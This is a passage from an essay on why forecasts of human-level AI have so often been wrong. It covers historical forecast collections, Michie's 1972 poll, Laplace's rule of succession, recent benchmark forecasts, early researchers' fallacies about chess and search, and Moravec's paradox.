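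That column recorded how people had arrived at their forecasts. Other columns covered methods such as causal models, extrapolating trends and philosophical arguments. "Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued carefully from computer hardware would therefore have been counted among the "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

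Because of the mix-up, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appear at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert, depending on whether they gave reasons for the forecast. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were among the non-experts. The experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation from Minsky is doubtful.

So the figure of 21 out of 62 does not describe experts. The overall figure, 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) falling 16 to 25 years ahead, is unaffected because it does not depend on who counts as an expert. For Grace's correction, Armstrong calculated new shares using AI Impacts' edited collection and its classification of the forecasters by what they did. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence, rather than on a part of AI such as vision or language.

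| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The saying fits AGI researchers and futurists fairly well. It fits other AI researchers badly, since nearly as many of them put human-level AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away. The groups are small, with only about a dozen AGI researchers and eight or nine "others", so one person can shift a share in the "others" group by more than ten percentage points.

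The median forecast in the edited collection puts AI thirty years ahead, so half of the forecasts fall within thirty years. If that half were spread evenly over those years, with no preference for twenty, about a quarter of all forecasts would lie between 10 and 25 years ahead. The actual share is 36%, a difference of six or seven forecasts in a collection of about sixty. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* similarly found weak evidence of a cluster around twenty years and little evidence that a bias had caused it.

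Forecasters most often predicted human-level AI in ten to twenty-five years, and more of those predictions were near twenty than ten. But almost two-thirds of forecasters gave an answer outside that range, so "always a decade away" is wrong as a description of the whole field.

### Whose forecasts these are

AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65, even after adding some that the original search had missed. It removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, results of large surveys that the collection had counted as single forecasts, and entries that were not really about general AI.

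Most of the 65 remaining forecasts come from a narrow circle. Muehlhauser traced 46 of them, about 70%, to three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Kruel published most of these interviews on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, which had also commissioned the search for forecasts. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. A search by people outside this circle might well have found different forecasts.

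It is hard to say whether forecasters have always expected AI in about the same number of years. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a forecast was made and the number of years it allowed, so later forecasters did not allow much more time than earlier ones. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of each other, so a change would have had little time to show. All six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance once in 64 times.

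People who publish forecasts may not be typical of their profession, since sceptics have less reason to write one down. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who were asked for a forecast rather than volunteering one. The median for AI researchers was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in Kruel's interviews, if those count as a survey. In a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, the median was seven years later than in comparable statements. Across seven such comparisons, the survey date was clearly later in three, two years earlier in one, and within the expected range in the other three. AI Impacts estimated that survey dates were roughly a decade later overall.

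Surveys can still be biased by who chooses to enter a field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers throughout the range, by about five years among the most optimistic of each group and by sixty or more among the least optimistic. AGI researchers may know more, but selection could also produce a gap. Suppose a thousand students make honest, imprecise guesses about when human-level AI will arrive, and the fifty with the earliest dates go into AGI research. The average guess of those fifty will be too early even if the thousand are right on average. AI Impacts guessed that this kind of selection could bring a group's median forward by about two decades, and that the tendency to publish early dates accounts for less than one decade.

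### The poll of 1972

An opinion poll published in Donald Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) is the best evidence that early researchers as a group did not predict human-level AI in twenty years. It surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie, who led research in the field at Edinburgh, thought there was no objective basis for predicting its progress, so he could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

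About 27% of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used included this poll as one forecast, and accidentally included it again under the names of two other researchers who had cited it. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the collection, and the poll covers several times as many people as all of those combined.

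Grace took the median answer to be fifty years, longer than in almost any survey since. That figure may be too high, because the survey seems to have offered only five answers, and someone who expected thirty-five years may have had to choose fifty. If the answers stand for ranges, as Muehlhauser reads them, we know only that the median lay between twenty and fifty years. On either reading, most of these researchers expected a longer wait than Simon had predicted.

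The forecasts in Michie's poll were not especially accurate. Only the quarter or so of respondents who said twenty years had been proved wrong by 2015, when Grace wrote. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, so about 59% have now been wrong. The remaining 42% said "more than fifty years", which has no end date and so can't turn out to be too early. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie hardly described the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself.

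Michie's article also contains an early form of the difficulty claim. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way about and handling objects, after a lifetime of practice they hardly notice, and so they mistake these tasks for simple ones. He added that "experience of research in robotics is a swift and certain cure" for this mistake. The poll did not ask people for their reasons, so it can't show whether those who had done robotics research gave the longer forecasts.

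### Can "ten years" be a consistent forecast?

A forecaster who says "ten years" in 1960 and "ten years" again in 1970 seems to have learned nothing. Yet there is a simple model in which both forecasts are consistent. Suppose human-level AI requires some discovery that has the same chance of happening every year, however long people have already waited. If the yearly rate is λ, the probability of waiting t years without the discovery is e^(−λt). The median wait is the time at which this probability falls to one half:

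t = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

If the chance of achieving human-level AI stays at about 7% a year, the median wait is ten years, and it is still ten years after a decade without success. Someone who believes this model can therefore keep forecasting a ten-year wait throughout a career without contradiction.

But the model can also be checked against the past. If the median wait is ten years, each decade has an even chance of passing without human-level AI. Seven decades passed between the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 and 2026. The probability of all seven passing without it is (½)⁷, or 1/128, so a longer median wait fits the record better.

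| Median wait | Chance per year | Probability of seventy empty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 9% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 20% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 62% |

A constant forecast of ten years looks very bad by this standard. People's forecasts were closer to twenty years, and a constant forecast of twenty looks poor but not absurd, because an unlucky run of that length would happen about one time in eleven.

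Forecasters can also use the record to choose between rates. A forecaster in 1956 might have thought that a median wait of ten years for human-level AI was as likely as one of a hundred. The chance of seventy years passing without it is 0.8% at the faster rate and 62% at the slower one, so the slower rate is now about 79 times as probable. A sensible forecaster who began with both possibilities in mind would therefore have given longer and longer forecasts.

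The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard rule for this kind of learning. His example was a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every day so far, and who wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed a fixed but unknown chance of success on each trial, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After n trials that have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next t trials also fail is

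(n + 1) / (n + t + 1)

which falls to one half when t = n + 1. So after n failed years, the median wait is n + 1 years. Counting from 1956, someone using the rule would have forecast a further 11 years in 1966 and 71 years in 2026. Each empty year adds a year to the wait and moves the predicted date two years later.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good added eight years to his estimated wait for AI, exactly the pace that Laplace's rule prescribes. There is no sign that he used the rule, which would have given him shorter waits in both years. The collection as a whole, with its correlation of 0.13, shows much less of this adjustment for the passing of time.

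When nothing marks where one trial ends and the next begins, Laplace's rule can give different forecasts from the same evidence, depending on how time is divided. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this flaw with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and calculates a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten failed trials and gets 11/21, or just over one half.

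Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to make the trials arbitrarily short. After T years without success, the probability of at least t more is 1/(1 + t/T), whatever unit of time is used, and the median wait is T. This makes little difference for human-level AI because the record is already long. The chance of success in the ten years after 2026 is 12.5% with the new formula and 12.3% with yearly trials, both far below the 50% implied by a forecast of "ten years".

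A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Here that means an even chance of human-level AI in the first year after Dartmouth, which even Simon did not expect. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson used the rule to calculate a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, which he considered too high for this reason. He preferred a first-year chance of around 1 in 300, based on how often ambitious but feasible technologies succeed and how often inventions transform society. In his version of the model, that gives an even chance of success within the first 300 years and lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 to 4%.

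Someone who starts with so low an estimate, and expects to wait centuries, learns little from seventy years of failure. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2036 below about 5% must have got most of that pessimism from something other than the failures so far.

### Why a year is the wrong unit

Both models treat every year as an equally good opportunity. That would make sense if the field's resources had stayed constant, but in 1956 a handful of researchers shared a few slow computers, and in 2026 AI companies are spending billions. If progress depends on researchers and computing power, a year in the 2020s is equivalent to many years in the 1960s.

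The choice of what counts as a trial can change the forecast by decades, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, each doubling of the computing power behind the largest AI system is one trial, and that power doubled every two years from 1956 to 2010 and every six months after that. This gives 27 trials by 2010 and another 32 by 2026. After these 59 failures, Laplace's rule gives a median wait of 60 more trials, or 30 years at two trials a year. Applying the same rule to the same period, but counting each year as a trial, gives a median wait of 71 years.

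Davidson did this with real estimates. Under his middle assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if trials grow with researchers' total working time, and 15% if they grow with computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He assumed that spending on computation would reach only $1 billion by 2036. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue a hundred times that, so he probably allowed for too few trials.

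If chips or money run short instead, as Erdil expects, trials become rarer and the wait in years gets longer.

Davidson's method is a form of the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past forecasts or projects turned out, without modelling the case itself. He describes its user as someone who went into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year, about how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. The method is useful to anyone who has just watched an impressive demonstration, but it leaves out everything AI has learned to do since 1956. The person in isolation would not know that machines can now hold a conversation or prove an open conjecture, and would make the same forecast if machines could still only play draughts.

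### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026 that people can check

Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason to expect poor forecasts of human-level AI. Experts in any field judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that kind of feedback. Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue do provide it, often within a year. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score.)

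Todd scored forecasts of this kind in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks readers could have corrected for this by taking "six months" to mean six to eighteen months.

Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, but several were still far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% in September 2026. He says his forecast was too low partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misjudged how scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling,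 so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

People who were even more optimistic had done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that 421 people answered at the start of 2025. Most found it through the newsletter and social media posts of a group that follows AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of computer security and somewhat too high for one of programming.

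| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey participants | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (computer security) score, end of 2025 | The same | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) score, end of 2025 | The same | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
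| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's "almost everyone" therefore depends on who is asked, just as the older averages did. The enthusiasts who would pull a collection of human-level AI forecasts towards early dates also most accurately predicted the next year's benchmark results. Even they expected only about half the revenue that the companies later earned.

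The largest error was in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers answered the survey behind the last row of the table, and their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records a much bolder forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. That forecast counts as false, although it was wrong by only nine months.

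Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, has superintelligence arriving in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

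On shorter-term questions, forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress, but not always. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and seven years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had been "just right". Open Philanthropy found mixed results in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications.

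These results do not show that forecasts of human-level AI are now too late. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve on each benchmark and also underestimate how much will remain to be done once AI has mastered them all. Most forecasters in 2025 made the first mistake, and early researchers arguably made the second. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later. Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, differ by years on when human-level AI will arrive, largely because they disagree about what a high score means, and a better record of predicting scores can't settle that disagreement.

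The tests in the table also involve no physical work, so even if AI passed all of them earlier than every forecast, that would not be evidence for or against the difficulty claim. The 2016 milestones did include some physical tasks, such as folding laundry, which AI had not achieved by 2023.

A forecast of something much closer to human-level AI can be checked soon, while the forecasters are still in their jobs. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters in Kokotajlo's group expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best human researchers. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029.

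## Why success at reasoning tasks led to short forecasts

The early researchers who expected human-level AI soon had usually just seen a computer do something new, such as proving a theorem or playing a legal game of chess. To forecast a date from that, they also had to assume something about how one achievement relates to the rest of intelligence, or how soon the next would follow.

### Chess as the core of intelligence

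In 1955 Newell surveyed the problems of programming a computer to play chess. He suggested some solutions, but he thought they were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. A year later a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1957 another program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board, and that November Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

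In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) recounts that Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw presented their own chess program in 1958 and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power that was still missing. He reports that a ten-year-old novice beat their program in 35 moves in October 1960.

Researchers cared about chess because they expected it to help them understand human intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that young scientists of the time had faith that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. In people, good chess takes planning, memory and judgement, so it seemed that a machine able to beat the champion would have these abilities too and could apply them to other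 problems.

But a machine can get the same result in a different way. The Logic Theorist, which used rules of thumb to imitate human problem-solving, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. A later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without such rules. Deep Blue won at chess largely by examining far more positions than any person could. McCarthy later wrote that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*). In other words, a chess player has few enough sensible moves for a computer to examine them, while someone running a restaurant has no such list of moves.

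Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play chess badly. So even if a computer had become champion by the forecast date, it would have been unsafe to infer general intelligence from its chess.

### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation also began with a quick success. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that replaced words with their equivalents in another language. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that so many problems had been easy to solve that people felt a working system was near, but these were the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. According to Dreyfus, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years. The main result was a better understanding of how complicated grammar and meaning are.

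Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. People who make it assume that a working demonstration starts a continuous path to the goal, and that more of the same work will get them there. Dreyfus remarked that by this reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

The fallacy could lead to very specific forecasts. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter had a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but it took about sixty years longer than he forecast.

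A decade later Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could follow typed English commands to move simulated blocks. Dreyfus (1992) recalled in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that it looked as though researchers only had to extend such miniature worlds, combine them and make them more realistic. Researchers then tried to write programs that could understand children's stories, and found that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing ten million facts would be enough, but by 1982 he was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken.

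Knowing about the fallacy did little to prevent it. In 1959 Bar-Hillel mocked a colleague's forecast that a machine would be able to read a printed page within two years, then relayed an estimate that a reliable and versatile one would take five. More than five years later, no such machine was close to being built.

Dreyfus's argument also has a weakness, since critics, like researchers, can't tell whether the path from a demonstration to the goal is continuous without knowing what lies between them. In 1965 he took several years of slow progress as a sign that AI might be near its limit, but progress would also have been slow if the methods were sound and the computers weren't fast enough.

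### How the cost of search explodes

Many early programs worked by search. They listed the possible steps from a starting point, then the possible steps after each of those, and so on until they found a solution. If there are b options at every step, the number of different sequences of d steps is

b × b × … × b = bᵈ

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. The table assumes a computer that checks a million sequences a second, and shows the growth for ten options per step and for a program that can safely ignore seven of the ten.

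| Steps ahead | Sequences with 10 options | Time needed | Sequences with 3 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | A thousandth of a second | 27 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 729 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes | 19,683 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 11.6 days | 531,441 |

If a program has to consider ten options at each step, looking twelve steps ahead takes a billion times as much work as looking three ahead, even though a program that looks three ahead seems to be a quarter of the way there. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, that speedup takes fifteen years.

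Draughts made it easy to underestimate how quickly the number of possible move sequences grows as a program looks further ahead. Players must capture when they can, and pieces block one another, which leaves few legal moves, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. Arthur Samuel's program beat a former champion of Connecticut. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a program that runs a thousand times faster can look only about one more move ahead for each side. Shannon was the first to calculate the number of possible chess games, which is 10¹²⁰. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, notes that this is more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

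Newell and Simon cared so much about heuristics because they understood the problem. A rule of thumb that removes seven of ten options at each step reduces a trillion sequences to about half a million (see the last column of the table). It is hard to find a rule that doesn't also remove the best move. Newell once suggested that a program should occasionally consider sacrificing its queen. Dreyfus replied that it should consider this when the sacrifice was relevant, and nobody knew how to write a rule for deciding when it was.

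People seem to play chess without much search. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus examined a transcript in which a player, thinking aloud, first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then started to calculate. Chess programs imitated the calculation but had nothing that corresponded to the noticing. So even in chess, researchers had made progress on the part that a player can explain and had left out something closer to perception. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who worked on pattern recognition, suspected at the time that successes in problem-solving would "remain isolated technical triumphs" unless programs could also perceive patterns.

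The explosion slowed progress but did not stop it. Newell and Simon, and several others independently, invented a method called alpha-beta, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case it reduces the trillion sequences to about two million and still finds the same move. With this method and much faster chips, computers eventually reached the championship by search. Later programs, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned which moves were worth examining, an ability something like the noticing that Dreyfus had found missing in digital computers.

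### Names that assume success

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) mocked how researchers named their programs, eight years before McDermott warned of an "AI Winter". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and sees it run may be tempted to conclude that the program understands something, although the name is the only evidence. In a passage Mitchell quotes, McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding.

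Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver, for example, solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat must carry both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. It also solved other puzzles of about that difficulty. If it had been called "puzzle searcher", fewer people would have thought that general problem-solving was nearly achieved.

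McDermott also described a researcher who identifies the faults in a program's first version and then behaves as if the second were already written. The programming blogger Ireson-Paine explains that this inhibits further research. It could also shorten forecasts, since anyone estimating the remaining work would count the second version as done.

It is uncertain how much naming contributed to the early dates. Names could easily mislead journalists and funders, but Simon knew exactly what his programs did. McDermott thought researchers misled themselves most of all, but he was criticizing his own field and had not measured the effect. He admitted to the same faults and expected that other fields had equally bad ones.

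### Hardware, effort and insight

Forecasts based on computing power, such as Moravec's and Kurzweil's, avoid the mistakes about chess and demonstrations because they don't depend on any particular program, but they have a different gap. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", a new idea that changes what is possible. Grind is fairly predictable. For example, companies' release dates for video games are often too early but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law is the extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve.

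Forecasters who rely on hardware assume that human-level AI will take more work but no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no reason for this assumption.

Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They wrote in 2012 that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would solve such problems, and that the age of this one suggested it would not be solved soon. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a problem that has been open for 153 years about an 8% chance of being solved in the next fourteen. Armstrong and Sotala were right that insight is hard to predict, but the proof came sooner than they had suggested.

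The proof also makes their distinction less clear. If a machine can find new mathematical ideas when it has enough computing time, some of what used to require insight depends instead on chips and money. That would make forecasts based on hardware more reasonable than they were in 1999, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

A forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows how effort and insight can both matter. Mitchell quotes him as saying that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections. The largest networks had only billions, he said, but "I'm sure the hardware people will fix that". Larger networks did learn to read and discuss documents, but they also relied on a new design, the transformer, which Mitchell in 2021 still listed among the approaches that had shown only "preliminary promise".

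Faster hardware can also hide a lack of new ideas. Brooks, whom Mitchell quotes, thinks researchers stayed on the wrong path for so long because "Moore's law just kept feeding us". Old methods did a little more every year, and people mistook this for progress in understanding intelligence. The expert systems of the 1980s, which used twenty-year-old techniques, fit his description.

### Pressure to exaggerate

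Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, gave *Fortune* a simpler explanation in 1982. When money for AI was hard to get, he said, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A laboratory that promises results in ten years can look better to a funder than one that honestly says forty, and the next applicant may then have to promise at least as much.

Winston was speaking from experience, but his explanation does not fit the dates very well. If a shortage of money had been the main cause of short forecasts, they should have become more common after the cuts of the early 1970s, but they became rare. Researchers may have exaggerated what their next program would do without saying anything about human-level AI. Funding pressure also can't easily explain why about a quarter of the respondents to the 1972 poll expected adult human-level intelligence within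 twenty years, since their answers would not have helped them get grants.

The incentive is still there, though. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years later

Mitchell (2021) explains overconfident forecasts by combining several of these causes. People assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. They expect tasks to be as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. They describe machines in words normally used for human minds. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain and does not require a body.

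The assumption of a continuum is a version of the first-step fallacy. Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, the question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, all of which people had hailed as steps towards broader intelligence. Mitchell was right about Deep Blue, whose methods led to little outside games. But "step toward general intelligence", the description Mitchell objected to, has turned out to be fair for GPT-3. Developers made larger models of the same general kind and trained them further, and these can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. One clue at the time was that GPT-3 did many different tasks moderately well, rather than one superbly as Deep Blue did.

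The mistake about easy and hard tasks explains early optimism better than it explains more recent views. Researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", while Mitchell agreed with the psychologist Gary Marcus that charades would be much harder for a machine. But in 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Although Mitchell saw this as another case of underestimating unconscious thought, Ng was treating quick recognition as easy and long reasoning as hard, the reverse of what Simon had assumed, so at least some researchers were no longer making the original mistake by then.

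Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint about names to tests. Machines had beaten the measured human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and journalists announced in headlines that computers were becoming better than people at reading. Mitchell objected that such tests cover only limited versions of the skills they are meant to measure, and that a machine can often pass by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Her objection to the tests was sound, but it did not show that machines were far from reading well, and they became good readers within a few years.

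The fallacy about the brain involves the dependence claim, and the main evidence against that claim is reasoning by systems without bodies. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell listed a fifth fallacy, the idea of a "pure" intelligence without the limits, biases and goals of any particular creature. Her paper treats this idea as part of the fallacy about the brain.

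Mitchell illustrates the fallacies with quotations and does not count how many forecasters reasoned this way. The fallacies plausibly explain how particular people went wrong, but the quotations are weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

### Why others were not persuaded

Many researchers saw the same programs as Simon and Minsky and did not expect human-level AI soon, so the demonstrations alone can't have been enough to produce a short forecast. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have agreed with them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have come closer to Shannon and Pierce's view, especially if he had read Dreyfus's 1965 critique. He considers that critique largely correct and says AI researchers hardly responded to it, but he admits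 that he can't know how it would have seemed to him without hindsight.

Even Shannon was not consistently cautious. In 1961 he stressed how poor computers were at pattern recognition and judgement, yet Mitchell quotes him from the same year as confidently expecting something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within ten or fifteen years.

The mistakes described so far should lead people to predict human-level AI too early, but forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. Shannon suggested a reason in 1963. He wrote that people extend trends in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so prophecies are more often than not "far too conservative". Someone who learned from the 1960s to dismiss every impressive program as a dead end would have been badly wrong about language models.

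Good's forecasts are the hardest to explain by success at reasoning. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the intelligence "of a small lizard, totally unable to play draughts". He thought a machine with the intelligence of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for only a small percentage more. He had accepted something close to the difficulty claim, since he thought most of the work lay in matching an animal that can't reason. He still expected the work to be finished by 1978.

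## Moravec's argument that reasoning is the smaller part of the difficulty

### Two early versions

Good based his view about lizards on evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, but its ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Whatever separates people from other animals therefore evolved in less than a thousandth of that time, which is why he thought matching a lizard was the main problem.

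Moravec attributed the higher cost of a baby to its larger brain, and treated it as an added expense rather than a second problem. He expected to teach the machine like a child, through demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. The weak point in his argument is that it measures difficulty by how long evolution took, since those billions of years also produced livers and immune systems, which computers don't need.

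Shannon came close to the same view in 1961, when he said that computers were poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. His explanation, which Muehlhauser quotes, was based on how computers and brains work, not on evolution. He said that a computer did one small operation at a time and that a single wrong connection would usually cause errors, while the brain seemed to use a large share of its neurons at once and to keep working when many of them failed. His list supports only part of Moravec's claim about difficulty, because judgement and insight belong more to reasoning than to perception.

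### Why seeing looks easy

Moravec came to the question through his work on the Stanford Cart, which lasted until 1980. The Cart was a wheeled robot with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. It could cross a cluttered room, but it moved one metre at a time and needed about fifteen minutes of computing before each move, so the trip took five hours. Yet computers of the same kind did arithmetic millions of times faster than people and ran expert systems at about human speed.

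Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, explained the contrast by the age of the skills involved. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and common-sense reasoning is perhaps a million years old. Deep, deliberate thinking is "little more than a parlor trick" that some people have learned in the last few thousand years. His 1988 book *Mind Children* made the argument famous, in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. There, abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, and people are "prodigious olympians" at perception and movement, "so good that we make the difficult look easy". The argument has five steps:

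1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for about a billion years, and on abstract thought for a tiny fraction of that time.
2. Selection is slow, so the brain performs the old skills very efficiently and the new ones badly.
3. The old skills run unconsciously, so people don't notice how much work they take.
4. People judge a task by the effort it costs them, so they think perception is easy and reasoning is hard.
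5. A machine has to match what the brain actually does, so perception and movement are the larger part of the job.

The argument depends mainly on the step about efficiency, which Moravec illustrated with addition. An average computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers in a second. He calculated that a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could add a thousand in the same time. A whole brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than the computer. People are slow at sums because they use the brain very inefficiently for arithmetic. When they look around a room, they use it about as efficiently as the imaginary adding circuit would, so a computer has to compete with the brain's full power.

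Human level is therefore a low standard for some tasks and a very high one for others. Moravec's later essay *The Universal Robot* compares two calculations of pi. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 decimal places by hand, and everything after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion places as a test. The same essay rates ordinary computers as a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, but only about equal at chess or proving theorems.

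Nobody could tell the programmers of symbolic AI the rules for recognising a cup, because the old skills are unconscious. A machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules, so this obstacle is now much smaller. The brain's efficiency would still be an obstacle with any programming method.

### From the retina to the whole brain

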